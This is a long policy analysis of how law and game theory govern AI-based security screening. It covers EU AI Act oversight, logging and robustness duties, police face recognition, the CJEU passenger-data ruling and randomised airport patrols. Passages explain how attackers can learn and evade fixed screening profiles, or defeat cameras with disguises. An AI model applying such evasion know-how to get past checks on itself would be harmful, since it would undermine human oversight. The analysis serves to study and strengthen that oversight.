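Article 13 requires the vendor to give the operator instructions for use. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the vendor tested and the operator can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that would change them. They must also explain how to collect and read the logs and, where appropriate, report how the system performs on particular groups of people. Article 13 does not give travellers a right to see the instructions for software that scores them.

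Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the vendor to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate. These authorities are among the main users of the technology, so the exception could easily cover most of its use.

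Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The article calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including corrupted training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It formally makes robustness against manipulation, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky had called for, a legal duty.

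Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the Act's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The European Union repeated this rule in the AI Act in 2026 to make it more visible. The preamble to the Omnibus limits the rule to requirements covered by the vendor's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act. The rule does not apply to accuracy or robustness, which need separate attention because a camera system can have excellent passwords and software updates and still fail to recognise a man in a patterned scarf.

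#### The operator's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to follow the instructions for use, assign trained and competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the vendor and the supervisory authority and suspend its use. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. A public authority may not use a system that it finds missing from the EU register.

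The Omnibus replaced a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning, but Article 26 still requires trained overseers.

Article 26 adds rules for retrospective face recognition in criminal investigations. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, the police must request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They must document every use in the police file and report annually to the supervisory and data protection authorities. They must never base a decision that harms someone legally on a match alone. Most British forces could not show that they had done the required checks on their own retrospective searches, and a duty to document each search would at least help reveal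 where checks were missing.

Police can leave "sensitive operational data" out of serious incident reports, the search records they hand over and annual reports. The term means police data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Some exception is necessary, because naming the target of a live investigation could ruin it. But the force will usually be the first to decide what is sensitive, and an examiner who receives an incomplete file may not be able to tell whether the missing part would have ruined a case or embarrassed the force.

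The Omnibus also allows operators of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Vendors could already do so. The change removes a possible excuse for not testing for bias. In the Bridges case, South Wales Police had almost no information about the race of the people its cameras scanned. An operator in that position may now collect such data under strict safeguards, but does not have to.

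#### Who checks, and what they may disclose

The vendor of a traveller risk score checks its own compliance before selling the system. A face recognition vendor can do the same if it has followed official European standards for all the requirements. Without such standards, it needs an outside assessment, which the supervisory authority carries out if the buyer is a police, immigration or asylum authority. Whether an outsider assesses a face recognition system before it is sold therefore depends partly on whether the standards are ready.

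Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets, source code and information that affects public or national security. If a police, immigration or asylum authority has developed its own system, the technical documents stay on its premises. Inspectors can demand immediate access or a copy, but only those with a security clearance may read the documents. Article 78 therefore restricts publication without preventing audits, much like the earlier example of a cleared inspector who audits an airport scanner in secret.

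Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also get documents. Under the Omnibus, they request these documents from the supervisory authority, which must, if necessary, obtain them from the vendor or operator without undue delay.

### The non-public register

The Act creates an EU database of high-risk systems, most of which is public. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 49*, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can open. Entries there contain less information. *Annex II*, from the European civil liberties monitor Statewatch, lists the numbered fields, so readers can compare it with Article 49(4) to see which ones are left out.

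| Entry | What the secure section contains | What the Act leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, high-risk system | Names and contacts, trade name, purpose, whether the system is on sale or in service, countries | The data it uses and its operating logic; details and a copy of any outside assessor's certificate; the declaration of conformity; instructions for use; an optional web link |
| Vendor, listed system that it considers not high-risk | Names and contacts, trade name, purpose, whether the system is on sale or in service | The exemption on which the vendor relies |
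| Operator | Names and contacts, link to the vendor's entry | Summaries of the fundamental rights and data protection assessments |
| Trial in real conditions | Identification number, vendor and operator, brief description, any suspension or end | Summary of the test plan |

A vendor can decide that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. The Omnibus shortened the registration entries for systems exempted this way, in every sector, by deleting the vendor's summary of its reasons and the list of countries. Article 49(4) still includes the list of countries in the secure section, although that field no longer exists.

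Secrecy could justify some of the omissions. A smuggler might learn something from the operating logic of a risk score or the instructions for a camera system, but probably less from a certificate number. More importantly, the public can't open the secure section, so leaving a field out mainly withholds the information from the supervisors who can. A shorter entry does less damage if somebody steals the database, but supervisors have to request the missing documents system by system. They can't search the register for every border system that uses nationality as an input, or use it to compare what police forces concluded about fundamental rights.

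The register is a useful start for supervisors, who can see that a system exists, who sells it and which authorities use it. Journalists and lawyers do not get this information.

### The draft logging standards

Article 12 does not list the events that most systems must log. Two technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but both were still drafts when their status was last recorded.

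The European draft standard is prEN 18229-1, written by a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the committee submitted it to enquiry, a round of comments by national standards bodies, on 28 May 2026. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the Serbian standards institute's entry for the draft, lists 27 July as the end of that stage. CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the logging duty starts for Annex III systems. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, vendors that follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers, but following a draft does not give them that presumption.

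The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. It describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. It reached its final draft in spring 2026, and a standards catalogue still listed it as a final draft in November. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard provides the technical foundation, while the European one connects it to the Act and creates the presumption of conformity.

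#### What the European draft means by traceability

The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning from its automatic logs, well enough for an authority or the vendor to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This test is fairly narrow. A face recognition system could pass it on a day when it misidentified everyone it flagged, because it was the right version used for its intended purpose. The definition also does not include the person flagged or a court's expert among those who might need the reconstruction.

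The vendor decides how much traceability a system needs, but the draft ties the decision to the harm the system could do. The vendor identifies hazardous situations, then consults a table that sets extra requirements according to their characteristics. The first entry covers irreversible harm, for which the logs must last long enough for somebody to identify the harm and attribute it. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, so a wrongful conviction ought to count. If a defendant learns fourteen months after his arrest that face recognition led the police to him, the six-month minimum in Article 26 does not help him. A vendor that applied the draft's rule properly would have provided for longer storage, though the operator would still have to keep the files.

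The draft is less helpful about attackers. Its examples of events to log include changes in a system's security status, but a note to the definition of "hazard" counts threats and vulnerabilities as hazards only if they are themselves a source of harm. This leaves room for a vendor to argue that a disguise that defeats a camera is not a hazard, because the harm comes from the wanted man who walks past. A sensible assessor would reject that argument.

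The draft has a separate clause for remote biometric identification. It covers the four subjects for which the Act requires a minimum record: the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who review the results.

### The record of one alert

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces the four fields that paragraph 3 requires. Suppose that on Saturday 6 May 2028 police in an EU country use a new live face recognition system outside a railway station. They have the necessary national law and a judge's approval to look for three murder suspects. The cameras run from 14.00 to 18.00 and about 20,000 people walk past. At 15.12 the software matches a man to one of the suspects. Two officers confirm the match and their colleagues arrest him. He turns out to be somebody else, and his lawyer complains.

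| Required field | Entry in this case | What an examiner can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | 6 May 2028, 14.00 to 18.00 | Whether the cameras ran only during the approved hours | When the alert occurred, unless the image carries a time |
| Reference database | "Station watchlist, 6 May" | Whether the police used the approved list | Who was on it, if the force kept only the name of the list |
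| Input data that led to a match | The camera image of the man's face | Whether the image was sharp, and how closely he resembles the suspect's photograph | Anything about the faces that caused no alert |
| People who verified the result | The names of the two officers | Whether two people took part, and whether they had the right training | What each of them concluded, and how long they looked |

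With this record, the examiner can establish that the police used the system when they were allowed to, and can question the two officers. If the force has kept the suspect's photograph, the examiner can compare it with the camera image and judge whether a careful person would have confused the two men. He can also look for patterns across deployments. If the same two officers verified sixty matches in one hour, they probably did not look at many of them properly.

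He cannot tell from the four fields why the software raised the alert, because they do not include the similarity score, the alarm threshold or the software version. If the force had lowered the threshold that morning to catch more suspects, the required record would be the same. He could run the two photographs through the system again, but he would not know whether he was using the version that produced the alert.

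The general part of Article 12 may fill some of these gaps. Because logs have to reveal substantial changes and support monitoring, a careful vendor would also record the version and the threshold. The four fields are a minimum, but a vendor who records only those can argue that the law requires no more. London's police are not bound by the Act, but they already publish the threshold and an estimate of the number of faces seen for each deployment.

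The record is least useful for showing what the system missed. If the alert at 15.12 was the only one, the required fields contain nothing about the other 19,999 or so people. If one of the real suspects walked past at 16.30 in a hat that prevented the software from recognizing him, the log would be the same as if he had stayed at home. An examiner therefore can't calculate a detection rate from it. Nor can the examiner calculate the false alarm rate, because the number of faces is not a required field. As in Bridges, a controlled test would provide the missing information without storing everyone's face.

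If national law has waived the requirement for a second officer, the fourth field may contain only one name. It may even be unclear whether the field applies, because it refers to the people who carry out the two-person check.

### Where the Act does not reach

The EU AI Act does not bind the American armed forces or British police forces. It excludes military uses, so European defence ministries are left to write their own rules too.

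#### Military and national security rules

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) analysed the 2012 version, which covers partly autonomous weapons as well as those that can select and engage targets without human intervention. That version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that can't complete an engagement as its operator intended should end it or request further input.

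The directive also requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, and realistic tests to show that the weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt to it. Armies need such tests because their enemies will certainly study the weapon. The directive is more explicit about adversarial testing than the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Article 15 of the Act lists kinds of attack but does not call for such testing, which the Act requires only of developers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks.

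Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation's argument that control and judgement are different. An operator may control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgement if he reflexively presses a button to approve each strike the system recommends. The same objection applies to the two officers in the log above, because a record can show that they approved the match but not that they thought about it.

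The directive does not apply to cyberspace systems used in cyberspace operations, so its testing rules do not cover military software that breaks into an enemy's network.

In October 2024 the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI, with a framework of minimum practices for the riskiest uses by defence and intelligence agencies. In November the UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on "dependable" AI. Like Directive 3000.09, these are instructions from a government to its own staff. A president or minister can rewrite them without a vote, whereas the EU needed its Parliament and member states to agree before it could change a date. The institutions that must follow these rules also largely check their own compliance, so the documents can set requirements and perhaps produce records, but they provide little independent oversight.

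#### The planned British law

British police currently use face recognition under data protection law, human rights law, the equality duty applied in Bridges and their own policies. The Home Office calls these arrangements a "vast patchwork", according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. In November 2026 the government announced that it would replace these arrangements with a specific law.

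Under the plan, deployments would have to be proportionate and based on intelligence. Police would have to show, with evidence from independent tests, that the technology does not discriminate by age, gender or race. A new independent body would consult on a code of practice and could pause deployments. That power would go well beyond the ICO's recent audits, which required the forces' consent. Under the EU rule in Article 26, by contrast, the operator has to suspend its own system when it sees a risk.

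The plan puts into law much of what the Court of Appeal asked of South Wales Police in 2020, and makes independent testing a general requirement. Its main weakness so far is record-keeping. Simon Randall, who runs the video privacy company Pimloc, told Biometric Update that the government had not explained who could access the data, how others could reuse it or how long the police could keep it. Without rules on storage, the new body might have the power to stop a deployment but lack the records it needs to decide whether to do so. The problem is an old one, and Merseyside Police has held back from using face recognition because some 300,000 of its custody photographs are overdue for deletion.

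The government also announced that independent tests had found a new Idemia algorithm for retrospective searches to be highly accurate and free of bias, and that forces could have it in 2027. A test can show only that any difference between groups was too small to detect in a particular sample and at a particular threshold, so it cannot establish that an algorithm is free of bias. A force that chooses another threshold may get a different result.

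### Requirements without thresholds

Despite their different origins, these texts require that the system be tested before use, in conditions like those it will meet, and that a person be able to understand and overrule it. The EU rules and dependability, the subject of JSP 936, also presuppose that the people running a system know its limits. Only the EU texts describe in any detail the log a system must keep.

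None of these documents sets a maximum false alarm rate or a minimum detection rate. The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, the American directive requires "appropriate" judgement and "realistic" tests, and the British plan calls for technology that does not discriminate, without defining how large a difference between groups would count. The Act gives exact numbers only for procedure: six months of logs, 48 hours to request authorisation, and two people to verify a match. An examiner can therefore find a police force in breach for deleting a log after five months, but not merely because its system misses half of the people on the watchlist.

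Leaving numerical limits out of statutes makes sense because the acceptable trade-off between missed threats and false alarms varies by use, and a fixed limit would soon be outdated.

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires vendors to define metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose, and then to test the system against them. Articles 13 and 15 require vendors to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so an examiner can check it. If a vendor declares a detection rate of 95% and a laboratory measures 70% under the stated conditions, the examiner has evidence that the declared rate is wrong.

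However, the vendor also chooses the metric, and some metrics are nearly useless for rare threats. If ten passengers in a million carry a weapon, a scanner that never raises an alarm is right about 999,990 of them, which gives it an accuracy of 99.999%. An authority that accepted this figure would comply with the wording of the law while approving a scanner that detects no weapons. It should require both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, with the test conditions for each.

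The texts set even fewer measurable requirements for resisting manipulation. One vendor might try ten published attacks on its face recognition system, while another pays skilled testers to attack its own for six months. Both could say they had taken appropriate measures under Article 15, and the Act sets no figure that an examiner could use to contradict the first vendor.

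## What predictability means, and for whom

The AI Act lets vendors choose how they measure accuracy, and a buyer who asks only for a "predictable" system gives them even more choice. Suppose a vendor tells an airport that its baggage scanner is predictable. The airport's engineer may be able to predict, to within a percentage point, what share of bags the scanner will flag next month, but not whether it will flag the next bag on the belt. The passenger who owns that bag can predict neither. A smuggler who has sent the same kind of parcel through six times may be quite sure whether the scanner will flag the seventh.

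The engineer's forecast also depends on what people pack. A figure that holds for business travellers in February may be useless in August, when families bring snorkels and toy guns. A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions of use that claims about its behaviour cover. A claim of predictability is complete once it names an aspect of the behaviour, a person who can foresee it, and an operating envelope.

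### Four senses of the word

People who call a security system predictable may mean any of these:

- The same input gives the same output.
- The error rate is stable.
- Failures occur where people expect them.
- The people whom the system governs know its rule.

A malware detector that its vendor no longer updates always gives the same output for the same input. Its error rate can still rise every month, because malware writers keep producing programs that look less and less like the ones it was trained on.

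Random bag searches have a stable error rate, but their individual decisions aren't repeatable. If guards open a random 8% of bags, they may ignore a suitcase today and open it tomorrow. Over a year, though, the share of smuggled parcels they miss will hardly change.

A stable error rate does not show which cases a system gets wrong. The scanner in the earlier example, which always misses one of twenty kinds of weapon, has a stable error rate, but the airport can't plan around the gap until somebody works out which kind it misses.

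Suppose the police know that a camera network fails to recognise faces after dark. They can predict when it will fail, so they can send officers to the station entrance at dusk. But its error rate isn't stable, because longer nights make it miss more people in December than in June. I doubt many operators would prefer a stable error rate to a weakness they could plan around.

A border agency might announce that it will question everyone who paid cash for a one-way ticket. Travellers would know the rule, and the software would apply it the same way every time. Officers might catch several couriers in the first month. Once couriers started buying return tickets by card, the detection rate would collapse, even though the software had not changed.

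These examples also show why different people ask for different kinds of predictability. An examiner trying to reproduce an alert needs the same input to give the same output. A manager deciding how many screeners to employ needs a stable false alarm rate, which tests can estimate. Passengers mostly want to know what rule the system applies.

### Precedent and chess

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask for algorithms that are predictable to those they govern. Their argument rests on *stare decisis*, the legal principle that judges should follow past decisions whenever possible. They defend the principle because people need to know how courts will treat a contract when they write it, though it might baffle an engineer, who sees technology keep improving and seems to have little reason to tie the future to the past. In their view, the legal system has to give citizens a predictable environment in which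 they can optimise their own lives, but does not necessarily have to optimise society.

The argument counts against changing a security system frequently, and even against some changes that improve detection. A diabetic who has carried the same insulin pump through the same airport for years has learned what to expect. If a software update makes the scanner flag the pump, the new version may be better on average and still disrupt her travel. An operator who accepted the argument would announce such changes and might skip the smallest improvements.

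Smugglers can also plan around rules they can predict. Both honest parties to a contract gain from knowing how a court will interpret it, but a border agency gains nothing when a smuggler learns how it assesses a booking. Even the law does not offer that kind of predictability. Drivers can look up the speed limit, but the police don't have to tell them where patrol cars are hidden. On this view, a traveller is entitled to know what she may not carry, but has a weaker claim to know what will make an officer search her. She still has some claim, because a search delays an innocent person and takes away some of her dignity.

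Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chess example concerns what a system's builders can predict. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, although its programmers could not have said what it would play. They could not store a reply to every position because there are too many, and if they had programmed in the moves they thought best, the machine would have played no better than they did. To build a program stronger than themselves, they had to give up predicting its particular moves, but they could still be confident that the moves would tend to steer the game towards a win.

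Bostrom and Yudkowsky call the individual moves local behaviour and the win a non-local criterion. They use the example to introduce the problem of generally intelligent machines, whose makers may have to guarantee safe consequences without knowing what the machines will do. They compare such a maker to an engineer who assures everyone that his aeroplane design is very safe but has no idea how the aeroplane will fly, or whether it will flap its wings. They think this may be the only kind of guarantee possible for such a machine, but they insist on some way to tell a trustworthy assurance from hope.

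An airport buying a baggage scanner is in a milder version of this position. Nobody can foresee every alarm that a large neural network will raise, but the airport might reasonably buy the scanner anyway, given good evidence that it will find most weapons. Such evidence is easier to get in chess, where the rules limit what an opponent can do, both players see who has won, and programmers can play thousands of practice games. Smugglers can invent new methods, and when a pistol gets through, there is no record that the scanner missed it. Even in chess, programmers could be only so confident of winning, since an earlier version of Deep Blue had lost a match to Kasparov in 1996.

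A strong chess program is unpredictable to an opponent who can't calculate as far ahead, but if it always replies to a position in the same way, an opponent with a copy can find out its replies before the game. Malware writers can likewise buy a copy of a detector and run it, so the difficulty of predicting its output by reasoning alone gives little protection against them.

According to the precedent argument, individual decisions should be predictable for the benefit of the people subject to them, whereas the chess example illustrates giving up that predictability for a better outcome. A traveller could accept that no one can explain each alarm and still object when an alarm makes her miss her flight.

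### Ligue des droits humains

The EU's highest court had to decide how much predictability a state may give up when it screens air passengers. Passenger name records, or PNR data, are the files airlines keep on bookings, with details such as the itinerary, payment and baggage. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send them to a passenger information unit in each member state, which searches them for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the EU court. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) summarises the ruling, which upheld the directive only because the judges read its powers narrowly.

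The screening software first compares each passenger's data with databases of wanted people and objects, and with "pre-determined criteria". *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023), a legal study from the University of Groningen, gives examples of such criteria: a credit card that traffickers have used, an oddly inconvenient route, or baggage that does not fit the itinerary. A member of the unit's staff must then review each hit individually before the unit passes it to the police or another authority.

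According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the word "pre-determined" rules out "self-learning systems ('machine learning')" that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review. If a system gives a late booking three points on Monday and, after learning from the week's hits, gives it five on Friday, nobody determined the Friday weight before the software applied it.

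The criteria must still change over time, but the judgment forbids any change that no person has made or checked. The directive requires regular reviews, which, according to the judgment, should respond to new circumstances and use experience to reduce false positives. The criteria must also take account of facts both for and against a passenger, and must not disadvantage people of a particular ethnic origin or religion, even through neutral wording.

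The judges' second reason was that the way AI works might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a hit. The official reviewing the hit would then have no reasons to check, and the passenger could not effectively challenge it in court, for example by arguing that it was discriminatory.

The judgment does not require the state to publish its criteria. It gives different people different degrees of knowledge:

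| Person or body | What they must be able to learn |
|---|---|
| Passenger, before going to court | How the criteria and programs work, well enough to decide whether to sue, but not necessarily the criteria themselves |
| Passenger, in court | The grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria, unless state security is under threat |
| Judge | The grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them |
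| Data protection officer | All the data the unit processes, along with its criteria and databases |
| National supervisory authority | Whether the processing is lawful, with the power to include the criteria and databases in its audits |

The first row is the hardest to apply. An agency could tell a passenger that its software considers how people pay and when they book, but that would hardly help him decide whether to sue. It could instead tell him that paying cash within two days of departure adds thirty points, but that would reveal the criterion itself. The judgment contains no example of an explanation between these two.

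A passenger also has to know that there was a hit. A 2023 article on the law blog Verfassungsblog infers that authorities may have to notify people after a verified match, which neither the directive nor most national laws expressly require. The Groningen study criticizes the court more generally for prescribing safeguards without explaining how to implement them. It found too little public information to establish how the national systems work. In the Netherlands, for example, the available documents do not specify what part the government's travel data portal plays in generating the criteria.

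#### How far the ban reaches

Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, read the judgment broadly. His press release from the same day, *Court ruling on passenger data*, announced that authorities may not use black-box machine learning to assign risk values. A contribution to Verfassungsblog (2023), however, calls the key passage "rather ambiguous" and suggests that it may let authorities use machine learning to set criteria, though only under very strict conditions.

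The two reasons in the judgment would rule out different systems. If engineers train a neural network on old bookings, test it and then freeze it, it can't modify itself, so the ban on self-learning systems does not literally cover it. Yet its hits may be just as hard to explain as those of a network that keeps learning. The ban does cover a short list of rules that a program revises every night without human review, even though an official can read the list and see exactly why it flagged someone.

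A third design might satisfy both reasons. A program searches past cases for patterns and proposes criteria. Officials reject some and write the rest as rules, which the software applies until the next review. The officials would need to understand why a pattern might indicate crime. If they approve whatever the program proposes, the criteria are formally pre-determined, but the program in effect chooses them.

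I think the narrow reading is closer to the court's words, but the broad one better fits its purpose, because a passenger given no intelligible reason for a hit has the same difficulty in court whether the network stopped learning last year or last night. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, another commentary, says that "open questions abound", and this question affects more than airline bookings. Another article on Verfassungsblog (2023) considers what the ruling means for the EU's planned travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need visas, and for a proposed law on finding child sexual abuse material online. Both could involve self-learning algorithms.

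### When predictability helps the attacker

The Court of Justice wanted criteria to stay fixed until people review them. Fixed criteria also give attackers time to learn who or what gets through.

Attackers can learn to predict a security system even when its rules are secret. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which used a secret profile to choose passengers for extra checks. In *Carnival Booth*, a student paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) pointed out that passengers could tell whether the system had selected them. Members of a terrorist group could therefore find out which of them it did not select, without learning anything about the profile. Chakrabarti and Strauss presumed that the profile stayed the same for long periods because the Department of Justice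 certified it only periodically. If so, the certification, which was meant to guard against discrimination, also made the system easier to predict.

They compared CAPS with a system that chooses passengers at random. In both, staff can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. A thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and the ordinary checks catch him 25% of the time. The random system therefore catches

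0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29% of attackers.

The version of CAPS in the comparison selects 2% of passengers at random and 6% by profile. If *q* is the chance that the profile selects the attacker, the system catches him with probability

0.75 × (0.02 + *q*) + 0.25 × (0.98 − *q*) = 0.26 + 0.5*q*.

The two systems are equally good when *q* is 6%, and profiling is better above that. If the group has found a member whom the profile never selects, *q* is zero and the figure falls to 26%, three percentage points below random selection (the paper mistakenly gives four). In simulations with several assumed distributions of risk scores, the advantage of profiling disappeared after a few trial journeys, even when the profile was very accurate.

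Chakrabarti and Strauss chose the 75% and 25% arbitrarily, so their result shows that profiling can be worse than a lottery, but not how much worse it was at real airports. Their formula also supports a stronger case for profiling than they make. If the profile flagged 60% of attackers who had not tested it, the airport would catch 56% of them, compared with 29% under the lottery. Profiling would then catch 27 percentage points more of the attackers who haven't learned the system and three points fewer of those who have, so it would catch more attackers overall unless more than nine in ten had learned the system. Still, the attackers an airport fears most are probably the patient, well-organised groups that could learn it.

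Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, questioned two other assumptions made by Chakrabarti and Strauss: that a group can keep trying new members until one gets through, and that the computer rates each member independently. A real group may be small, and intelligence services may notice that its members know each other. Chakrabarti and Strauss also ignored the possibility that attackers who discover their chances are poor may be deterred.

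In their example, a lone attacker goes ahead only if his chance of success is at least 25%. Ordinary checks stop him 20% of the time and thorough ones 85% of the time, and the profile has a 60% chance of selecting him for thorough checks. If he attacks without testing the system, he succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 41%. If he tests it first, there is a 60% chance that he finds he is selected and abandons the plan, because his chance of success would be only 15%. Otherwise he attacks and succeeds 80% of the time. Testing therefore lowers his chance of success from 41% to 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, so the airport is safer when he learns how the system treats him.

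The result is fragile, because with the same figures, a group of two whose ratings are independent has a 64% chance that at least one member is not selected, and a 51% chance of success. The example also counts an abandoned attack as a success for security, although Martonosi and Barnett acknowledge that the attacker may go elsewhere. Still, the example shows that predictability can deter attackers as well as help them, and which effect is larger depends on how many people the attacker can try.

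Martonosi and Barnett concluded that better basic screening may matter more than better profiling. If few passengers are selected at random, the chance of stopping an attacker is roughly *b* + *qe*, where *b* is the detection rate of the basic checks, *q* is, as before, the chance of selection by profile, and *e* is the extra detection from a thorough search. In their example this is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 59%. Raising *b* by five percentage points raises the total by five points, if the thorough search improves equally, while raising *q* by five points adds only about three. An attacker can't avoid the basic checks by looking harmless, because everyone goes through them.

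### Randomised patrols

A fixed guard schedule has the same problem as a fixed profile, because attackers can watch for gaps and plan around them. The police at Los Angeles International Airport do not have enough people to cover every place all the time. Since August 2007, the airport has used software called ARMOR to vary the position of police checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols inside the terminals. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the software's design.

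The software treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. The police move first by choosing the probability of guarding each place. The game is also Bayesian, meaning that the police are unsure what kind of attacker they face and assign a probability to each kind. *ARMOR Security for Los Angeles International Airport* explains that treating all the options equally isn't enough, because some places matter more and some patrols cost more.

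A smaller game shows why the weights matter. One patrol has to protect two sites, the first worth 3 and the second worth 2. If the patrol always guards the first site, the attacker attacks the second and the defender loses 2. If it always guards the second, the defender loses 3.

Now let the patrol guard the first site with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*. An attack on the first site costs the defender 3(1 − *p*) on average, and an attack on the second costs 2*p*. The attacker chooses whichever is larger, so the defender does best when they are equal:

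3(1 − *p*) = 2*p*, which gives *p* = 0.6 and an expected loss of 1.2.

| Chance of guarding the first site | Expected loss if attacked: first site | Expected loss if attacked: second site | What the attacker can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 (a fair coin) | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 (never) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Knowing that the defender guards the more valuable site with probability 0.6 doesn't help the attacker, because both sites then offer him the same expected payoff. Choosing by a fair coin would be worse for the defender, who would guard the more valuable site too rarely.

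The calculation assumes exactly one attack, on one site, and a patrol that always stops an attack where it is present. It also assumes that both sides value the sites in the same way, that the defender cares only about the average loss, and that the attacker can't see where the patrol is before choosing a site. The assumption that the patrol always succeeds matters less than some of the others. If the patrol stops only 80% of the attacks it meets, the best probability becomes 0.65 and the expected loss rises to 1.44, which is still better than 2.

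If the timing assumption fails and the attacker learns each day's draw in advance, he always goes to the unguarded site. The defender then loses 2 on the 60% of days when the patrol is at the first site and 3 on the other 40%, an average of 2.4, which is worse than never randomising. The police could publish the 0.6 probability, but they have to keep the next day's roster secret.

People can also make a randomized schedule predictable without leaking anything. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, report that ARMOR's users can occasionally adjust or override the schedule to suit local constraints. This is sensible, since the software may lack information such as a road closure. But if a supervisor always moves the dogs away from one terminal at lunchtime, an observer may notice the pattern. Years of use at Los Angeles do not by themselves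 prove that the patrols prevented attacks, because attacks on any one airport are so rare that their absence is weak evidence.

### A known rule and an unknown decision

In the patrol game, everyone can know the rule while nobody outside the police knows today's decision. An airport could apply the same idea by announcing that it searches 8% of passengers at random, that a search takes about ten minutes, and that selection implies no suspicion. A traveller could then allow for a possible delay, much as Bostrom and Yudkowsky's citizen plans around the courts. A smuggler would also know the odds, but could not improve them by changing how he paid, whom he sent or what he wore. The same passenger might be searched one day and not another, so the airport would be giving up repeatable decisions in exchange for a public rule and a stable rate of searches.

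The rule behind a traveller risk score is harder to publish without making individual decisions predictable. The score involves no random draw, so if the agency publishes its criteria, their weights and the threshold, anyone can work out the decision in their own case. The agency can keep part of the rule secret, select some low-scoring travellers at random, or accept that some attackers will adjust their behaviour. The Court of Justice's division of knowledge between passengers, judges and supervisors is a version of the first option.

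Chance is also suitable for only some decisions. It can reasonably determine where a patrol goes or whose bag a guard opens, because these decisions only direct attention. It would be wrong to use it to determine whether two photographs show the same man or whether the police arrest him. A wrongly arrested man needs a reason that applies to him, and a random draw does not provide one.

When an airport selects passengers at random for bag searches, an officer who wants to search a particular passenger, perhaps because of a grudge, can claim that the computer picked her. A single search looks the same either way, so the airport would need a way to prove that the draw was fair.

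## How predictable behaviour is specified and tested

An airport can't test whether a baggage scanner is predictable until it has written down what the scanner should do, how often and in what conditions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same starting point for the US Department of Defense. It defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do its job without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". The developer backs this claim with an assurance case, a structured argument supported by evidence such as test results. The claim needs a scope because, according to the paper, nobody can test a neural network in every condition it might meet.

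### A specification for a baggage scanner

Suppose an airport screens 20,000 cabin bags a day and wants software to examine the X-ray images instead of people. Its specification might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Operating envelope | One cabin bag at a time, in either of two named trays, on a named scanner model with a named software version; the threats covered are pistols and knives with blades over 6 cm |
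| Detection rate | At least 99% of pistols and 95% of knives |
| False alarm rate | At most 5% of harmless bags, at the same alarm threshold |
| Permitted changes | Screen layout and language only; a change to the model, threshold, trays or scanner requires a new test |
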